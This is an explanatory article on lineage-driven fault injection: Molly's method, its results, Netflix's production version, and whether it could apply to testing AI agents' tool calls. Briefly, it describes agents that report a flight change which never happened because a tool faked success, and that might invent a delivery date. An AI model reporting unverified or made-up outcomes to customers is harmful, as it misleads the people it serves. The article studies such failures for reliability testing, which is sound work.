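# Lineage-driven fault injection for AI agents: finding the faults that defeat every fallback path

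## Success, redundancy and the question of what could have stopped it

Lineage-driven fault injection (LDFI) is a method for finding the failures that a system cannot survive. A tester starts from a successful run, traces the result back to everything it depended on, and works out the smallest group of failures that would have removed every known way of reaching it. The tester then deliberately causes those failures and observes what happens. Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein introduced the method in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015) for distributed systems, which are programs that run on many machines and cooperate by sending messages. A later version ran at Netflix on real viewers' requests.

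The same question applies to AI agents. An agent that gives a customer the right answer often had several possible routes to it, such as retrying a failed request or using another source. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell how many other routes remained, if any.

### Agents, tool calls and traces

An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) describes the usual loop. The model starts with one message of general instructions and another containing the task. It then produces a tool call, a request to an outside program, with its arguments, in a standard format. The software around the model runs the program and appends the output to the conversation, which the model reads before choosing its next action. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or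 the software reaches its step limit. The trace is the ordered record of every model message, tool call, result and error.

A fault is one deliberately introduced failure, such as a timeout, an outage or a wrong result, and a fault set is the group of faults that a tester injects together in one run. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, in which the tester picks a task and an agent, interferes with a tool call, records the trace and derives an outcome from it, such as whether the agent completed the task. The paper's own definition of a fault is narrower than the usual one, covering only cases where the tool misreports a fact that the authoritative record has right, so a plain timeout does not count.

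One of their cases shows why testers should not rely on the agent's report of the outcome. A customer asks an airline's agent to change a reservation. The researchers suppress the change but let the tool return a success message, and an agent that trusts the message tells the customer that the flight has changed. An agent can also mistake success for failure. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied tool calls that changed an outside system but whose confirmation was lost, so the agent saw a failure. In both situations, only the stored record shows what happened. A test therefore needs a success check, which determines whether the run achieved its goal without relying on the agent's report.

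### A worked example: the delivery date

Suppose a customer asks when an order will arrive, and an agent must reply with the delivery date. Four of its tools may bear on the question: an order database (O), a parcel tracker (T), a mailbox (B) and a warehouse web page (W). It can also look at a calendar. The success check compares the date in the reply with the true date, which the testers know. The first run goes like this:

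1. The agent calls O, and the call times out.
2. The agent calls O again and gets a tracking number.
3. The agent calls the calendar, which returns nothing useful.
4. The agent calls T with the tracking number and gets the delivery date.
5. The agent sends the date to the customer.

The date is right, so the run passes.

A benchmark that scores only outcomes would count this run as one success out of one, and the score would not reflect the timeout in step 1. The trace has more detail, but only about what happened. It doesn't show whether the mailbox or the warehouse page could have supplied the date, because the agent never opened either. It also doesn't show what the agent would have done if the second call to O had timed out as well. The agent might have searched the mailbox, or it might have made up a plausible date.

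Most agent benchmarks measure only this kind of success. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark with built-in faults, includes a comparison with six earlier ones, of which five had no fault injection and the sixth, StableToolBench, had it in part. In tests with AgentChaos, a tool with 65 preset fault configurations, injected faults lowered the share of tasks that agents solved at the first attempt by up to about 50 percentage points. The most severe faults were not the most harmful, since truncated and empty responses passed through the agents silently. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations each faced ten cases of each of twelve fault types and passed between 77 and 105 of the 120 cases. The average number of cases passed per fault type ranged from 4.2 to 10 out of 10.

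These numbers are useful for comparing agents, but they come from predefined lists of faults and don't show what could have prevented a particular success. In the delivery-date example, the tester wants to know which failure or combination of failures would have left the customer without a correct reply.

### Redundancy, supports and cuts

LDFI answers that question with two ideas, both stated in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016). The first is that fault tolerance is redundancy. *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* (Alvaro and Tymon) defines a system as fault tolerant, for a fixed set of faults, exactly if it operates correctly in every execution in which those faults occur. To do that, the system needs enough alternative ways of reaching the outcome. Fault tolerance is therefore always relative to a list of faults,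 and calling an agent "robust" without giving the list means very little.

A support is a set of steps sufficient to produce the outcome. A fallback is another support the system can use when one fails. A cut is a set of faults that breaks every known support, and it is minimal if removing any fault from it would leave at least one of those supports intact.

For example, two disks might each hold a copy of an encrypted file, with one key that opens both copies. The outcome "the owner reads the file" has two supports, {key, disk 1} and {key, disk 2}. Losing the key is a cut, and so is losing both disks. Losing disk 1 alone is not a cut, since disk 2 still works. Losing the key and disk 1 together is a cut, but not a minimal one, because losing the key is enough. The minimal cuts are {key} and {disk 1, disk 2}.

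A cut is only guaranteed to break the supports the tester knows about. Suppose a tester takes the key away and the owner still reads the file, from an unencrypted copy on a laptop that nobody had mentioned. The test has uncovered a third support, {laptop}, rather than a weakness. The minimal cuts are now {key, laptop} and {disk 1, disk 2, laptop}, so the tester has a better experiment to run next. Alvaro and Tymon describe LDFI as a loop in which each experiment either exposes a bug or reveals another way of reaching the outcome, which then constrains the next choice of faults. Software chooses the faults by turning the supports into a logical formula and passing it to a SAT solver, a program that finds true/false values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist.

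### Why not simply try failures at random?

The other idea is to reason backwards from a success. Alvaro and colleagues propose asking "how did this good thing happen" instead of the broader question of whether anything bad could ever happen. The answer is a lineage, also called provenance, which is the graph of data and steps that produced the outcome.

Working backwards from a success avoids having to test every combination of faults. Each possible fault is either in a fault set or out of it, so n possible faults give 2<sup>n</sup> fault sets, counting the empty one. Four tools with one kind of fault each give 16 sets. If each tool can suffer a timeout, an outage or a wrong result, in any combination, there are twelve possible faults and 4,096 sets for a single question about one parcel. With 100 possible faults there are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> sets, and testing one per second would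 take about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years.

Testers can shrink the problem with a fault budget, which caps the number and kinds of faults that the search may combine. With 100 possible faults, allowing at most two at a time still leaves 5,050 sets to try, and allowing at most three leaves 166,750. Agents need more than one run per set, because an agent may behave differently each time it encounters the same faults.

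According to Alvaro and colleagues, random search is simple and general, but it is unlikely to find "deep" failures that need several faults at once, and it wastes runs on faults that could not have affected the user. For example, if a system has 100 components and exactly one pair brings it down when both fail, a tester who tries pairs at random without repeating any will need about 2,500 attempts on average.

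Suppose the tester knows that the one recorded success used only five of the 100 components. If the system behaves the same way again, it will still succeed with any of the other 95 disabled, so only five single faults are worth trying. Now suppose the system survives all five by switching each time to the same second route, made of five different components. A pair of faults can cut both routes only if it takes one component from each, which leaves 25 pairs to try out of 4,950. This reasoning depends on the system behaving the same way on each run, which is harder to assume for agents.

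The saving depends on how much of what a system does is irrelevant to its result, and there is some evidence that this share is large for agents. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 traces from two Qwen3.5 models working on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for tools. It estimates that 68% of the tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. At that rate, a tester who disrupted a call at random would hit a dispensable one about two times in three. The calendar call in the delivery-date run looks dispensable in this way. The figure is rough because the diagnosis also looked for calls that could be merged into a neighbouring call, and such a call may still fetch something the answer needs. Both models also belong to one family, and a different agent may waste less.

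The saving in experiments is well documented for conventional software. At Netflix, Alvaro and colleagues faced roughly 2<sup>100</sup> possible fault sets for one type of request and covered that space, as their model represented it, in just under 200 experiments.

### What researchers have built for agents, and what they have not

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv and two of the wider web, on 4 December 2026, found no published system that runs the whole loop, from a successful trace through computed cuts to injection and back, on language-model agents. The searches were not exhaustive and did not cover news outlets, so such a system may exist. On present evidence, researchers have tested the full method on distributed programs and on Netflix's services, and several of its parts separately on agents. The claim that the parts will work together on an agent is an inference.

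Fault injection is the best developed of those parts. In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo (2025) presented an early injector that sits between an agent and its tools, arguing that robustness tests had concentrated on prompt attacks and neglected ordinary crashes and timeouts. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) adds 15 fault types for systems of cooperating agents and sorts how those systems coped into four tiers: mechanism, rule, prompt and reasoning. Fallbacks in the reasoning tier may not appear in an agent's source code, so a list drawn from the code could miss them.

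The people doing this work know about LDFI. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) mentions it as background but takes its faults from a taxonomy of communication failures between agents. Xu cites it as a way of selecting faults from data dependencies, but injects ten declared classes of fault at fixed points. Xu also recorded the model's responses and replayed them identically, which isolates the surrounding software but prevents the model from improvising. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) comes closer to the infrastructure LDFI needs. It joins tracing and injection, so an injected delay shows up in the trace on the step it hit, but a person still writes the configuration that picks the fault.

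Work on dependencies has mostly started with failed runs. *GRADE* (2026) adds a separate layer of dependencies to the trace, on the premise that the record of a run covers what an agent did but not what it relied on. *DeFA* (2026) builds a dependency graph to locate the earliest error whose correction would have rescued a failed run. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-runs the agent with altered steps to find changes that turn failure into success. *Before the Fall* also replays agents, on tasks that include orders and refunds, to find the point in a run from which failure becomes more likely than it was at the start. LDFI would apply much the same methods to successful runs, looking for faults that would make them fail.

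The closest related work, *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026), does start from successful runs. It creates impossible tasks to test whether agents notice that they are impossible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues ran three models on tasks with a fixed list of tools and kept the successful traces. They defined the critical tools as those that appeared in every successful trace, C = S<sub>1</sub> ∩ S<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ S<sub>k</sub>, where S<sub>j</sub> is the set of tools in the j-th trace. They then removed all the tools in C at once. From 2,327 solvable tasks, this produced 1,036 supposedly impossible ones, and when people checked a sample of 283, over 94% were impossible. This is encouraging for LDFI because it suggests that a few successful traces can reveal a good deal about what a task needs, at least when the list of tools is fixed.

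An intersection can miss combinations of faults, however. For the encrypted file, it would pick out the key, which both supports share, but miss {disk 1, disk 2}, because neither disk appears in both supports. When C holds several tools, removing them together doesn't show whether removing one would have been enough. The pipeline also has no step that feeds an agent's new route around the missing tools back into the calculation to change the next set of faults.

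## How the original method finds faults in distributed programs

Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein built a prototype called Molly to try out LDFI. Alvaro's doctoral dissertation, *Data-centric Programming for Distributed Systems* (2015), gives a full description.

Molly works on protocols, the rules machines follow when exchanging messages to complete a shared task. The tester writes a compact version of the protocol, and Molly runs it on simulated machines, called nodes, rather than on a live system.

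### What the tester supplies

Molly needs a program, the nodes and the connections between them, the program's inputs, and a condition that separates good runs from bad ones.

The program must be written in Dedalus, a research language in which everything a node holds is a record in a table. A Dedalus program is a list of if-then rules for deriving new records. The rule below is the core of a broadcast, where one node tries to get a message to all the others. The sign `:-` means "if".

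```
log(Receiver, Text)@async :- bcast(Sender, Text), node(Sender, Receiver);
```

The receiver logs the text if the sender is broadcasting it and has a connection to the receiver. The tag `@async` marks a conclusion that has to cross the network, so it takes effect later, on another node, and only if the message arrives. A rule without a tag derives a record on the same node at the same moment, and `@next` carries a record over to the node's next moment.

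Dedalus makes lineage easy to collect, because every derived record comes from a rule firing on other records. Molly adds a companion to each rule that logs which records the original rule used each time it fired. Netflix's services didn't provide such detailed lineage, so engineers there later used call graphs, which show only which service called which.

The condition has the form "if pre, then post". For a broadcast, pre holds when some node that has not crashed has the message, and post holds when no node is missing it. Loosely, if one surviving node has the message, they all must. A run violates the condition when pre holds and post does not. When pre does not hold, the run passes vacuously. For example, if the sender crashes before sending anything, no surviving node has the message, so none is missing a message that another has.

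The condition also must not specify anything that may legitimately vary. For example, nodes voting on a value may settle on a different one when a node crashes, so the condition should require only that they agree, not that they choose a particular value.

### The failure specification

A failure specification of three whole numbers limits the faults Molly can inject. Simulated time advances in steps, and a message sent at one step arrives at the next.

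- EOT ("end of time") is the number of steps a run may last.
- EFF ("end of finite failures") is the last step at which the network may lose messages.
- Crashes is the largest number of nodes that may crash. A crashed node never comes back.

Under the specification ⟨6, 4, 1⟩, a run lasts up to six steps (EOT = 6), the network may lose messages at steps 1 to 4 (EFF = 4), and at most one node may crash. EFF is always less than EOT, because otherwise Molly could defeat any protocol by dropping every message. The gap between them gives the program time to recover from message loss, much as real networks tend to have bad periods that end. Setting EFF to 0 leaves crashes as the only faults.

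Testers can set the numbers by hand, but normally Molly sweeps through values automatically. It starts with EFF at 0 and lengthens the run until the program meets the condition non-vacuously, then raises EFF. If Molly finds a violation, it lengthens the run again in case the program only needed more time. If EFF reaches EOT − 1 without a violation, Molly raises both numbers by one. The sweep continues until the tester's time limit.

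Three nodes can send six messages per step, so with EFF at 2 the network can lose any subset of 12 messages, which gives 4,096 fault sets without counting crashes.

The specification covers message loss, permanent crashes and temporary network partitions, which amount to losing all messages between two groups of nodes. It leaves out nodes that crash and come back having lost part of their memory. It also leaves out Byzantine faults, in which a node misbehaves arbitrarily, for instance by sending false data, so Molly has no equivalent for a parcel tracker that returns the wrong delivery date. Molly also does not vary the order or speed of message delivery.

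### From a success to a formula, and back to a run

Molly turns every fault into a deletion from a single table. Before the first run it translates the Dedalus program into ordinary logic rules with explicit times, and the broadcast rule becomes:

```
log(Receiver, Text, T+1) :- bcast(Sender, Text, T),
    node(Sender, Receiver, T), clock(Sender, Receiver, T);
```

The `clock` table has one record for each working connection at each step. To lose A's message to B at step 1, Molly deletes the record (A, B, 1). To crash A at step 2, it deletes all of A's records from step 2 onwards. The tester then has to find which deletions would make the good outcome disappear. Alvaro and Tymon point out that this is a familiar type of database problem, that of finding which changes to the stored data would change the answer to a query.

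The loop has five steps:

1. Molly runs the program with no faults and checks the condition.
2. It follows the companion rules' notes back from the outcome and assembles the lineage graph. The graph breaks down into separate proofs of the outcome, each of which is one support.
3. It writes a formula that is true exactly when every support is broken, and adds the limits from the failure specification.
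4. It passes the formula to a SAT solver. If there is no solution, no permitted combination of faults can prevent the outcome. Otherwise, each solution is a candidate set of faults.
5. It runs the program again under a candidate. If the run violates the condition, Molly reports a bug, with diagrams of the messages and the lineage. If the outcome appears anyway, the new run has a lineage of its own, and Molly returns to step 2.

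Molly stops when it finds a bug or runs out of candidates.

The formula is in conjunctive normal form, an AND of ORs. Losing any one message or node that a support relied on breaks that support, so each support becomes one clause that joins its possible faults with OR. A cut must break every support, so the formula joins these clauses with AND.

Alvaro and Andrus, in *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, a set of slides on the later work at Netflix, give a small example. A client's write goes out in two broadcasts, Bcast1 and Bcast2, and two replicas, RepA and RepB, each store it. Either replica could have received it from either broadcast, so there are four supports. If each name stands for the failure of that component, the formula is:

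(RepA OR Bcast1) AND (RepA OR Bcast2) AND (RepB OR Bcast1) AND (RepB OR Bcast2)

The formula is true if both replicas fail or both broadcasts fail, but not if only one of each fails. For example, if RepA and Bcast1 fail, the last clause is still false because RepB has the write from Bcast2. Mathematicians call the smallest solutions of such a problem minimal hitting sets.

### Broadcast as a match between programmer and adversary

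Alvaro explains the loop as a match between a programmer, who submits a broadcast protocol, and an adversary, who watches it run and chooses faults for the next run. Molly automates the adversary. In this match, node A has one message to broadcast to nodes B and C at step 1. Each run lasts four steps, the network may lose messages at steps 1 and 2, and one node may crash. Below, AB1 means that the network loses the message A sends to B at step 1.

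In simple broadcast, A sends the message once to each of the other nodes. B's copy has only one support, so the formula is just AB1. The adversary drops that message, and B never gets a copy.

In the retrying broadcast, the programmer adds a rule that makes A send the message again at every step. Message losses alone can no longer keep it from B, because they end at step 2 and A sends again at step 3. But every support for B's copy begins at A, so the adversary drops A's first message to B (AB1), lets its first message to C through, and crashes A at step 2. C then has the message and B never gets it. Alvaro describes this protocol as redundant in time but not in space. Crashing A at step 1 wouldn't expose a fault, because no surviving node would have the message and the run would pass vacuously. Molly skips faults like this, which break the precondition (pre) along with the postcondition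 (post).

**Relaying broadcast.** In a well-known protocol by Birman and colleagues, any node that receives the message for the first time sends a copy to all the others. B can get it directly from A or by way of C, so the formula is:

AB1 AND (AC1 OR CB2)

The adversary drops A's message to B and then C's relays. The protocol is redundant in space but not in time, so no node resends the message and B never receives it. The protocol is correct when nodes can crash but the network never loses a message. Alvaro uses it to show what happens when a proven component runs in an environment its proof did not cover.

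**Relaying and retrying.** In the version that wins, every node that has the message sends it to all the others at every step. Consider what C could have received by step 3. A's first message would do, and so would A's second, or A's first message to B followed by B's relay. The formula is:

(AB1 OR BC2) AND AC1 AND AC2

AC1 and AC2 each appear alone in a clause, so both messages must be lost, plus either AB1 or BC2. The smallest solutions are {AC1, AC2, AB1} and {AC1, AC2, BC2}. The failure specification permits both, so the adversary would win if runs ended at step 3.

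With a fourth step, the protocol recovers. A sends to C again at step 3, which adds the clause AC3, and the network may not lose messages that late. The adversary must therefore crash A, which uses its only crash. B can still relay the message at step 3 if it has received it in time, so the adversary must also keep the message from B. But then only A ever had the message, so no surviving node has it and the run passes vacuously. The adversary therefore has no way to make the protocol fail, and a single run without faults was enough to establish that.

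### Retries that appear only after a loss

The winning protocol never stops sending, which is wasteful but makes all of its redundancy visible in the first run. Practical protocols send a message only until the receiver acknowledges it. In the next protocol in the match, each node that has the message repeats it only to nodes that have not acknowledged it.

Alvaro gives the formula for B's copy, from the run without faults, as AB1 AND (AC1 OR CB2). The relaying protocol above has the same formula, so the two protocols look equally fragile from a clean run alone. But when the adversary drops AB1 and CB2, A receives no acknowledgement from B and sends the message again. This second attempt is a new support, absent from the first lineage graph because nothing had gone wrong in that run. If A resends at step 2, the formula gains the clause AB2, and the next candidate has to break that message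 too. In one such attempt that Alvaro illustrates, the adversary drops both messages and also crashes C, but A still gets through with another broadcast. Each cut reveals new supports, until the failure specification allows no more cuts and the programmer wins.

Molly therefore has to alternate between solving the formula and running the program with the faults in the solution. In this example, reporting those faults as a bug without running the program would be a false alarm. The run also reveals fallbacks that the program uses only under failure.

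These hidden fallbacks make the search longer. Molly covered the always-sending protocol in 11 runs, each 11 steps long with losses allowed up to step 10. The acknowledging protocol took 673 runs, even though each was only 8 steps long with losses allowed up to step 7. Alvaro attributes the difference to how much redundancy each run reveals, since a run that reveals many supports rules out many candidates at once.

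### What Molly found

Alvaro counts 14 fault-tolerant systems in the evaluation. Molly found bugs in seven and certified the other seven up to a limited depth, though his tables give figures for only five of the certified ones. To compare Molly with random injection, he added a mode to the same simulator that picks fault sets at random, without using lineage or the solver. The table lists the smallest settings that produce each bug, the number of possible fault sets at those settings, and the runs each method needed. The run counts for random injection are averages over 25 trials.

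| Program | EOT, EFF, Crashes | Possible fault sets | Random: runs to find the bug | Molly: runs to find the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple broadcast | 4, 2, 0 | 4.10 × 10<sup>3</sup> | 4.1 | 2 |
| Retrying broadcast | 4, 2, 1 | 4.07 × 10<sup>4</sup> | 75.2 | 3 |
| Relaying broadcast | 5, 3, 0 | 2.62 × 10<sup>5</sup> | 116.2 | 5 |
| Two-phase commit | 5, 0, 1 | 24 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Two-phase commit with termination protocol | 8, 0, 1 | 36 | 8.6 | 3 |
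| Three-phase commit | 9, 7, 1 | 2.43 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 40.6 | 55 |
| Kafka replication | 6, 4, 1 | 1.85 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,183.1 | 38 |

The three commit protocols are ways for several machines to agree whether to complete a transaction. In two-phase commit, a coordinator collects votes and announces the decision. If it crashes after collecting the votes but before announcing the decision, the other machines hold their locks and wait indefinitely. The termination protocol lets the waiting machines ask each other for the decision, which doesn't help if none of them knows it. Three-phase commit adds timeouts and another round of messages so that no machine waits forever, but it assumes that the network doesn't lose messages. When Molly was allowed to drop messages, it produced a run in which the coordinator aborted the transaction while two other machines committed it, which Alvaro considers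 arguably worse than waiting.

Kafka is a message queue that stores each write on several replicas. A separate service, Zookeeper, keeps a list of the up-to-date replicas, and the leading replica confirms a write to the client once every replica on that list has it. With three replicas, a confirmed write should survive one crash. One can take a run where it does survive and trace the reasons backward. The write is safe because replica B has a copy. The leader sent B that copy because B was on the list, and B was on the list because Zookeeper had received messages from it in time, though those messages might not have arrived.

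In Molly's counterexample, a brief partition cuts B and C off from Zookeeper and from replica A, so they drop off the list and A is left as leader and sole member. A accepts a write, confirms it immediately because there are no other replicas to wait for, and then crashes, losing the write. No component malfunctioned in the usual sense, and the bug requires two different kinds of fault, a partition followed by a crash.

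Molly found this bug in about 31 times fewer runs than random injection, taking 3.7 seconds instead of 133. Random injection did better on three-phase commit, needing 41 runs and 6.2 seconds, while Molly needed 55 runs and 9.6 seconds. Of the seven programs, only Kafka and the retrying and relaying broadcasts showed a tenfold or greater advantage for Molly. The number of possible fault sets is a poor predictor of how hard a bug is to find. Three-phase commit has more possible fault sets than Kafka, but roughly one random choice in forty exposes its bug, compared with about one in 1,200 for Kafka.

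Random injection eventually found all seven bugs, but Alvaro credits this to the simplified setting it shared with Molly, which had short runs, orderly messages and two basic kinds of fault.

None of the seven bugs was new. Two of the broadcast protocols are deliberately naive, and the weaknesses of the other broadcast protocol and the commit protocols were well known. The software engineer Kyle Kingsbury had already found the Kafka bug by hand. Molly tested an 18-line model that Alvaro wrote, not Kafka itself, and the model reduced Zookeeper to a single node. Alvaro chose what to model in detail on a hunch that the bug lay in the interaction between Kafka and Zookeeper. The evaluation shows that Molly can quickly recover known bugs from small models, but not how often it would find unknown ones.

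The savings are much larger where there is no bug to find. Random injection can never finish in that case, short of trying every fault set. Molly stops when it runs out of candidates. Alvaro gave each correct program 120 seconds and recorded how far Molly got:

| Program | EOT, EFF | Possible fault sets | Molly: runs to cover them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaying and retrying broadcast | 11, 10 | 8.07 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 11 |
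| Broadcast with acknowledgements | 8, 7 | 3.08 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 673 |
| Paxos (agreeing on one value) | 7, 6 | 4.81 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 173 |
| Bully protocol (electing a leader) | 10, 9 | 1.26 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2 |
| Flux (keeping two copies of a data stream in step) | 22, 21 | 6.20 × 10<sup>76</sup> | 187 |

Flux is a complicated protocol, and Alvaro believed this to be its most thorough validation up to that time.

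### What the completeness guarantee promises

The claim that 187 runs cover 10<sup>76</sup> possibilities rests on a theorem. Let P be the program and E its starting records, including the clock table, and write P(E) for everything that P derives from E. A falsifier of a good outcome g in P(E) is a set D of clock records whose removal prevents g, so that g is not in P(E \ D). A falsifier is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a falsifier. The theorem states that for every minimal falsifier D, LDFI returns a falsifier D′ that contains D. Therefore, if LDFI finds no permitted combination of faults that prevents the outcome, none exists.

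If a set of faults leaves one of the supports from the first run untouched, all of that support's messages arrive, its rules fire as before, and the outcome appears. Any set of faults that prevents the outcome must therefore break every support in the first run, which makes it a solution of the formula. Molly tests the solutions, so it can't miss such a set. It also can't report a false bug, because it reports only faults that broke the program in a test.

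Molly therefore does not have to know about every fallback in advance. If a support is missing from the lineage, the formula has one fewer clause, so the solver returns extra candidates and Molly wastes some runs testing them. A support that is in the lineage but would not really have produced the outcome is more dangerous, because it adds a clause that a genuine cut need not satisfy. The solver may then exclude that cut, and Molly would never test it.

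The argument gets harder when a rule fires because something is absent, as a retry does when no acknowledgement has arrived. Losing one message can then create a record elsewhere that disables a step the loss did not seem to affect. Molly can handle this in three ways. The first ignores the reasons for absences, which is fast but gives up the guarantee. The second uses placeholder records to represent what was missing, which Alvaro says works well in practice. The proof relies on the third, which treats everything that might have influenced the absence as a possible cause.

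The guarantee holds for one program, one set of inputs, one arrangement of nodes, one condition and one failure specification. Changing any of them requires a new search. The guarantee also holds only in Molly's model of time, where every message that arrives does so one step after it was sent. In a real network, nobody can tell a slow machine from a dead one, and some protocols are designed to handle that problem. For Paxos, Molly found no way to make the nodes disagree, but this does not mean that they will always reach a decision.

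The theorem's most important assumption is that the program is deterministic apart from the faults. A support that produced the outcome once must produce it every time the same faults occur. Otherwise, the program could fail under faults that leave a support intact, and the solver would have no reason to propose those faults. Alvaro notes that Molly can find bugs in protocols that make random choices, but that certifying such protocols would take further research. Alvaro and Tymon later called the reliance on determinism a shortcoming even for ordinary distributed systems, whose timing always varies, and suggested modelling redundancy with probabilities instead. A language model that samples its next action is much less deterministic than those systems.

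## How Netflix learned its fallbacks from production traces

Molly needs a program written in Dedalus, a log of every derivation, and the ability to rerun the same inputs under different faults. Netflix had none of these, and someone testing an agent has much the same problem. A language model contains no readable rules, a trace lists the tool calls but not what the model used from each result, and a second run of the same task may go differently. The version of LDFI that Alvaro and colleagues put into production at Netflix and described in 2016 is therefore the nearest precedent for applying the method to agents.

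Netflix's system consists of many microservices, small programs that are each run by their own team. One handles ratings, for example, and another playlists. A request from a television or phone enters through a gateway, Zuul, which passes it to the services it needs. Netflix already had two of the tools that LDFI requires. Its tracing service recorded which services each request used, and its fault injector, FIT (Failure Injection Testing), could make a chosen call fail for a chosen request. Zuul attached a label to the request identifying the call to break, and the label travelled with the request from service to service. Shared libraries read the label at fixed "injection points", such as cache lookups, database queries and calls to other services.

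People still had to choose the faults. According to InfoQ's *Monkeys in Labs Coats*, a report on a 2016 talk by Alvaro and Andrus, Andrus used to meet each service team, discuss what could go wrong and set up the tests by hand. He came across a recording of Alvaro explaining LDFI, and Alvaro then joined Netflix as a contractor for a summer to help automate this process.

### Call graphs in place of lineage

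Netflix had too many applications to rewrite in Dedalus, and some ran partners' code whose source was not always available, so Alvaro and colleagues took the applications' lineage from the tracing service's call graphs.

A call graph shows that the API service, which assembles the reply, called the ratings service, but not whether the reply depended on what came back. Including a service that didn't matter only wastes time, because the solver can use it to satisfy a clause and the tester then runs an experiment that breaks nothing. Leaving out a service that did matter is worse, because the solver could miss a genuine cut.

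Unlike a single run of Molly's broadcast protocols, a single call graph also shows no redundancy, because it records only the route the request took. For example, the API service can fall back to possibly outdated ratings if the ratings service crashes. That fallback code does not run during a normal request, so it does not appear in the graph.

A single call graph of four services gives a formula with one clause, which the failure of any of the four satisfies. So all 15 non-empty combinations of the services remain candidates, as in a brute-force search.

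### Reading success from the customer's device

In Molly, a successful outcome was a record in a table. At Netflix, the status code that a web service returns with each reply was the obvious substitute but an unreliable one, because applications used the codes inconsistently. Some returned "200 OK", which means success, with a reply that caused an error on the customer's screen. An agent's tool can mislead a tester in the same way, as when the airline's system confirmed a change it had not made.

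Alvaro and colleagues used reports that customers' devices already sent, which showed whether people could browse the catalogue, open a title and play it. Some injected faults also disabled the reporting, so the team counted missing reports as failures because they would rather investigate an occasional false alarm than overlook a real fault.

### Treating different requests as replays

To test a candidate cut, LDFI has to run the same interaction again. Netflix had no test environment as large as its live system, and it couldn't safely replay recorded requests on the live system. The services' stored data changed constantly, teams released new versions at any time, and repeating a request could change data.

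The team's solution was to group requests from different customers into classes and treat all the requests in a class as replays of one another. Ideally, two requests would belong to the same class if exactly the same combinations of faults defeated both. Nobody can check that in advance, so Alvaro and colleagues used a simpler rule. Two requests r and r′ are equivalent if they use the same set of services when nothing fails:

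r ~ r′ if and only if interaction(r) = interaction(r′)

Here interaction(r) is the set of services in the call graph of r. The order of the calls doesn't matter, so a request in which A calls B and B calls C is grouped with one in which A calls both B and C.

This rule is weaker than the ideal because two requests that use the same services in normal operation may have different fallbacks. If a fallback lets one of them succeed, LDFI adds that fallback to its model of the whole class, and the solver may then rule out a fault set that would make the other fail. Alvaro and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

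Zuul has to attach the fault label when a request arrives, before any trace shows which services the request will use. The team therefore trained a classifier on past traces to predict the set of services from the request's address, device type and other details. Because traces vary between requests, for instance when data is missing from a cache, the classifier assigned a class only when its confidence was high.

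Netflix began with a simpler method, which Andrus and Ben Schmaus describe in *Automated Failure Testing* (2016). Machine learning looked promising but slow to develop, so they tested only requests made through Falcor, a Netflix framework in which each request lists the data to fetch. In an example from Alvaro and Andrus, a request for bookmarks, a playlist and ratings maps to the class "bookmarks,playlist,ratings". The later paper counts the Falcor parameters among the classifier's most useful inputs. Because engineers kept changing the services, Netflix re-examined the classes every day and retired those that no longer received traffic.

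### How a harmless experiment adds a support

Grouping requests also let the team discover fallbacks. When an injected fault causes no error that a customer can see, LDFI adds that request's call graph to the class's model as a new support.

Netflix's post illustrates this with a request that uses the API service (A), ratings (R), playlists (P) and a fourth service (B). The table shows how the formula changes over two harmless experiments.

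| Experiment | Services used in the successful request | Clause added | Minimal cuts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | A, R, P, B | (A OR R OR P OR B) | {A}, {R}, {P}, {B} |
| Ratings fail | A, P, B | (A OR P OR B) | {A}, {P}, {B} |
| Playlists fail | A, PF, B | (A OR PF OR B) | {A}, {B}, {P, PF} |

The ratings experiment shows that the request does not need ratings. The playlist experiment reveals a fallback, PF, that takes over when the playlist service fails, so breaking the playlist service is now worth trying only if PF is broken too. The post also mistakenly lists {PF} as a solution of the final formula. With only PF down, the playlist service still works, so the clause (A OR P OR B) is false.

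Netflix's implementation computed every solution and picked at random from the smallest, so it tried single faults before pairs. Suppose that failing A alone breaks the request, and so does failing B alone. Larger fault sets that include either one don't need testing, which leaves {P, PF} as the only minimal cut to test. If that breaks the request too, five experiments have settled all 31 non-empty combinations of the five components, because the harmless experiments also remove the need to test sets that leave a working support intact.

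Like Molly's guarantee, this reasoning depends on deterministic behaviour. Netflix's live services were only approximately deterministic, so the team needed a rule for judging a batch of requests together.

### The 75 percent rule

According to Netflix's post, the team ran each experiment for 20 to 30 seconds on a tiny share of customers, aiming for at least ten usable requests. They discarded requests in which the intended fault had not occurred, which could happen when a request was put in the wrong class. They counted a fault set as a bug only if more than 75 percent of the remaining requests failed, or at least eight out of ten.

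Some requests fail for reasons unrelated to the injected fault, so a threshold reduces false alarms, but it also hides partial failures. If requests fail independently and a fault set defeats nine in ten, a batch of ten will contain at least eight failures about 93 percent of the time. If the fault set defeats only half of the requests, a batch will reach that threshold about 5 percent of the time, so the fault set would usually count as harmless. The successful requests might then add their route to the model, and later searches would treat that route as fully dependable. This risk is greater for agents, whose fallbacks often work on some runs and not on others.

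The small batches limited the harm to customers. In the post's illustrative calculation, 500 experiments a day, each affecting ten customers, could harm at most 5,000 people. If one experiment in ten found a failure, about 500 people would encounter it, and retries would succeed for some of them.

### The App Boot case

Alvaro and colleagues tested the system on App Boot, the request a device sends when someone opens the Netflix app. It loads the data the app needs and the first list of videos. The request involves about 100 services and hundreds of possible failure points, and a failure there can keep a customer from watching anything.

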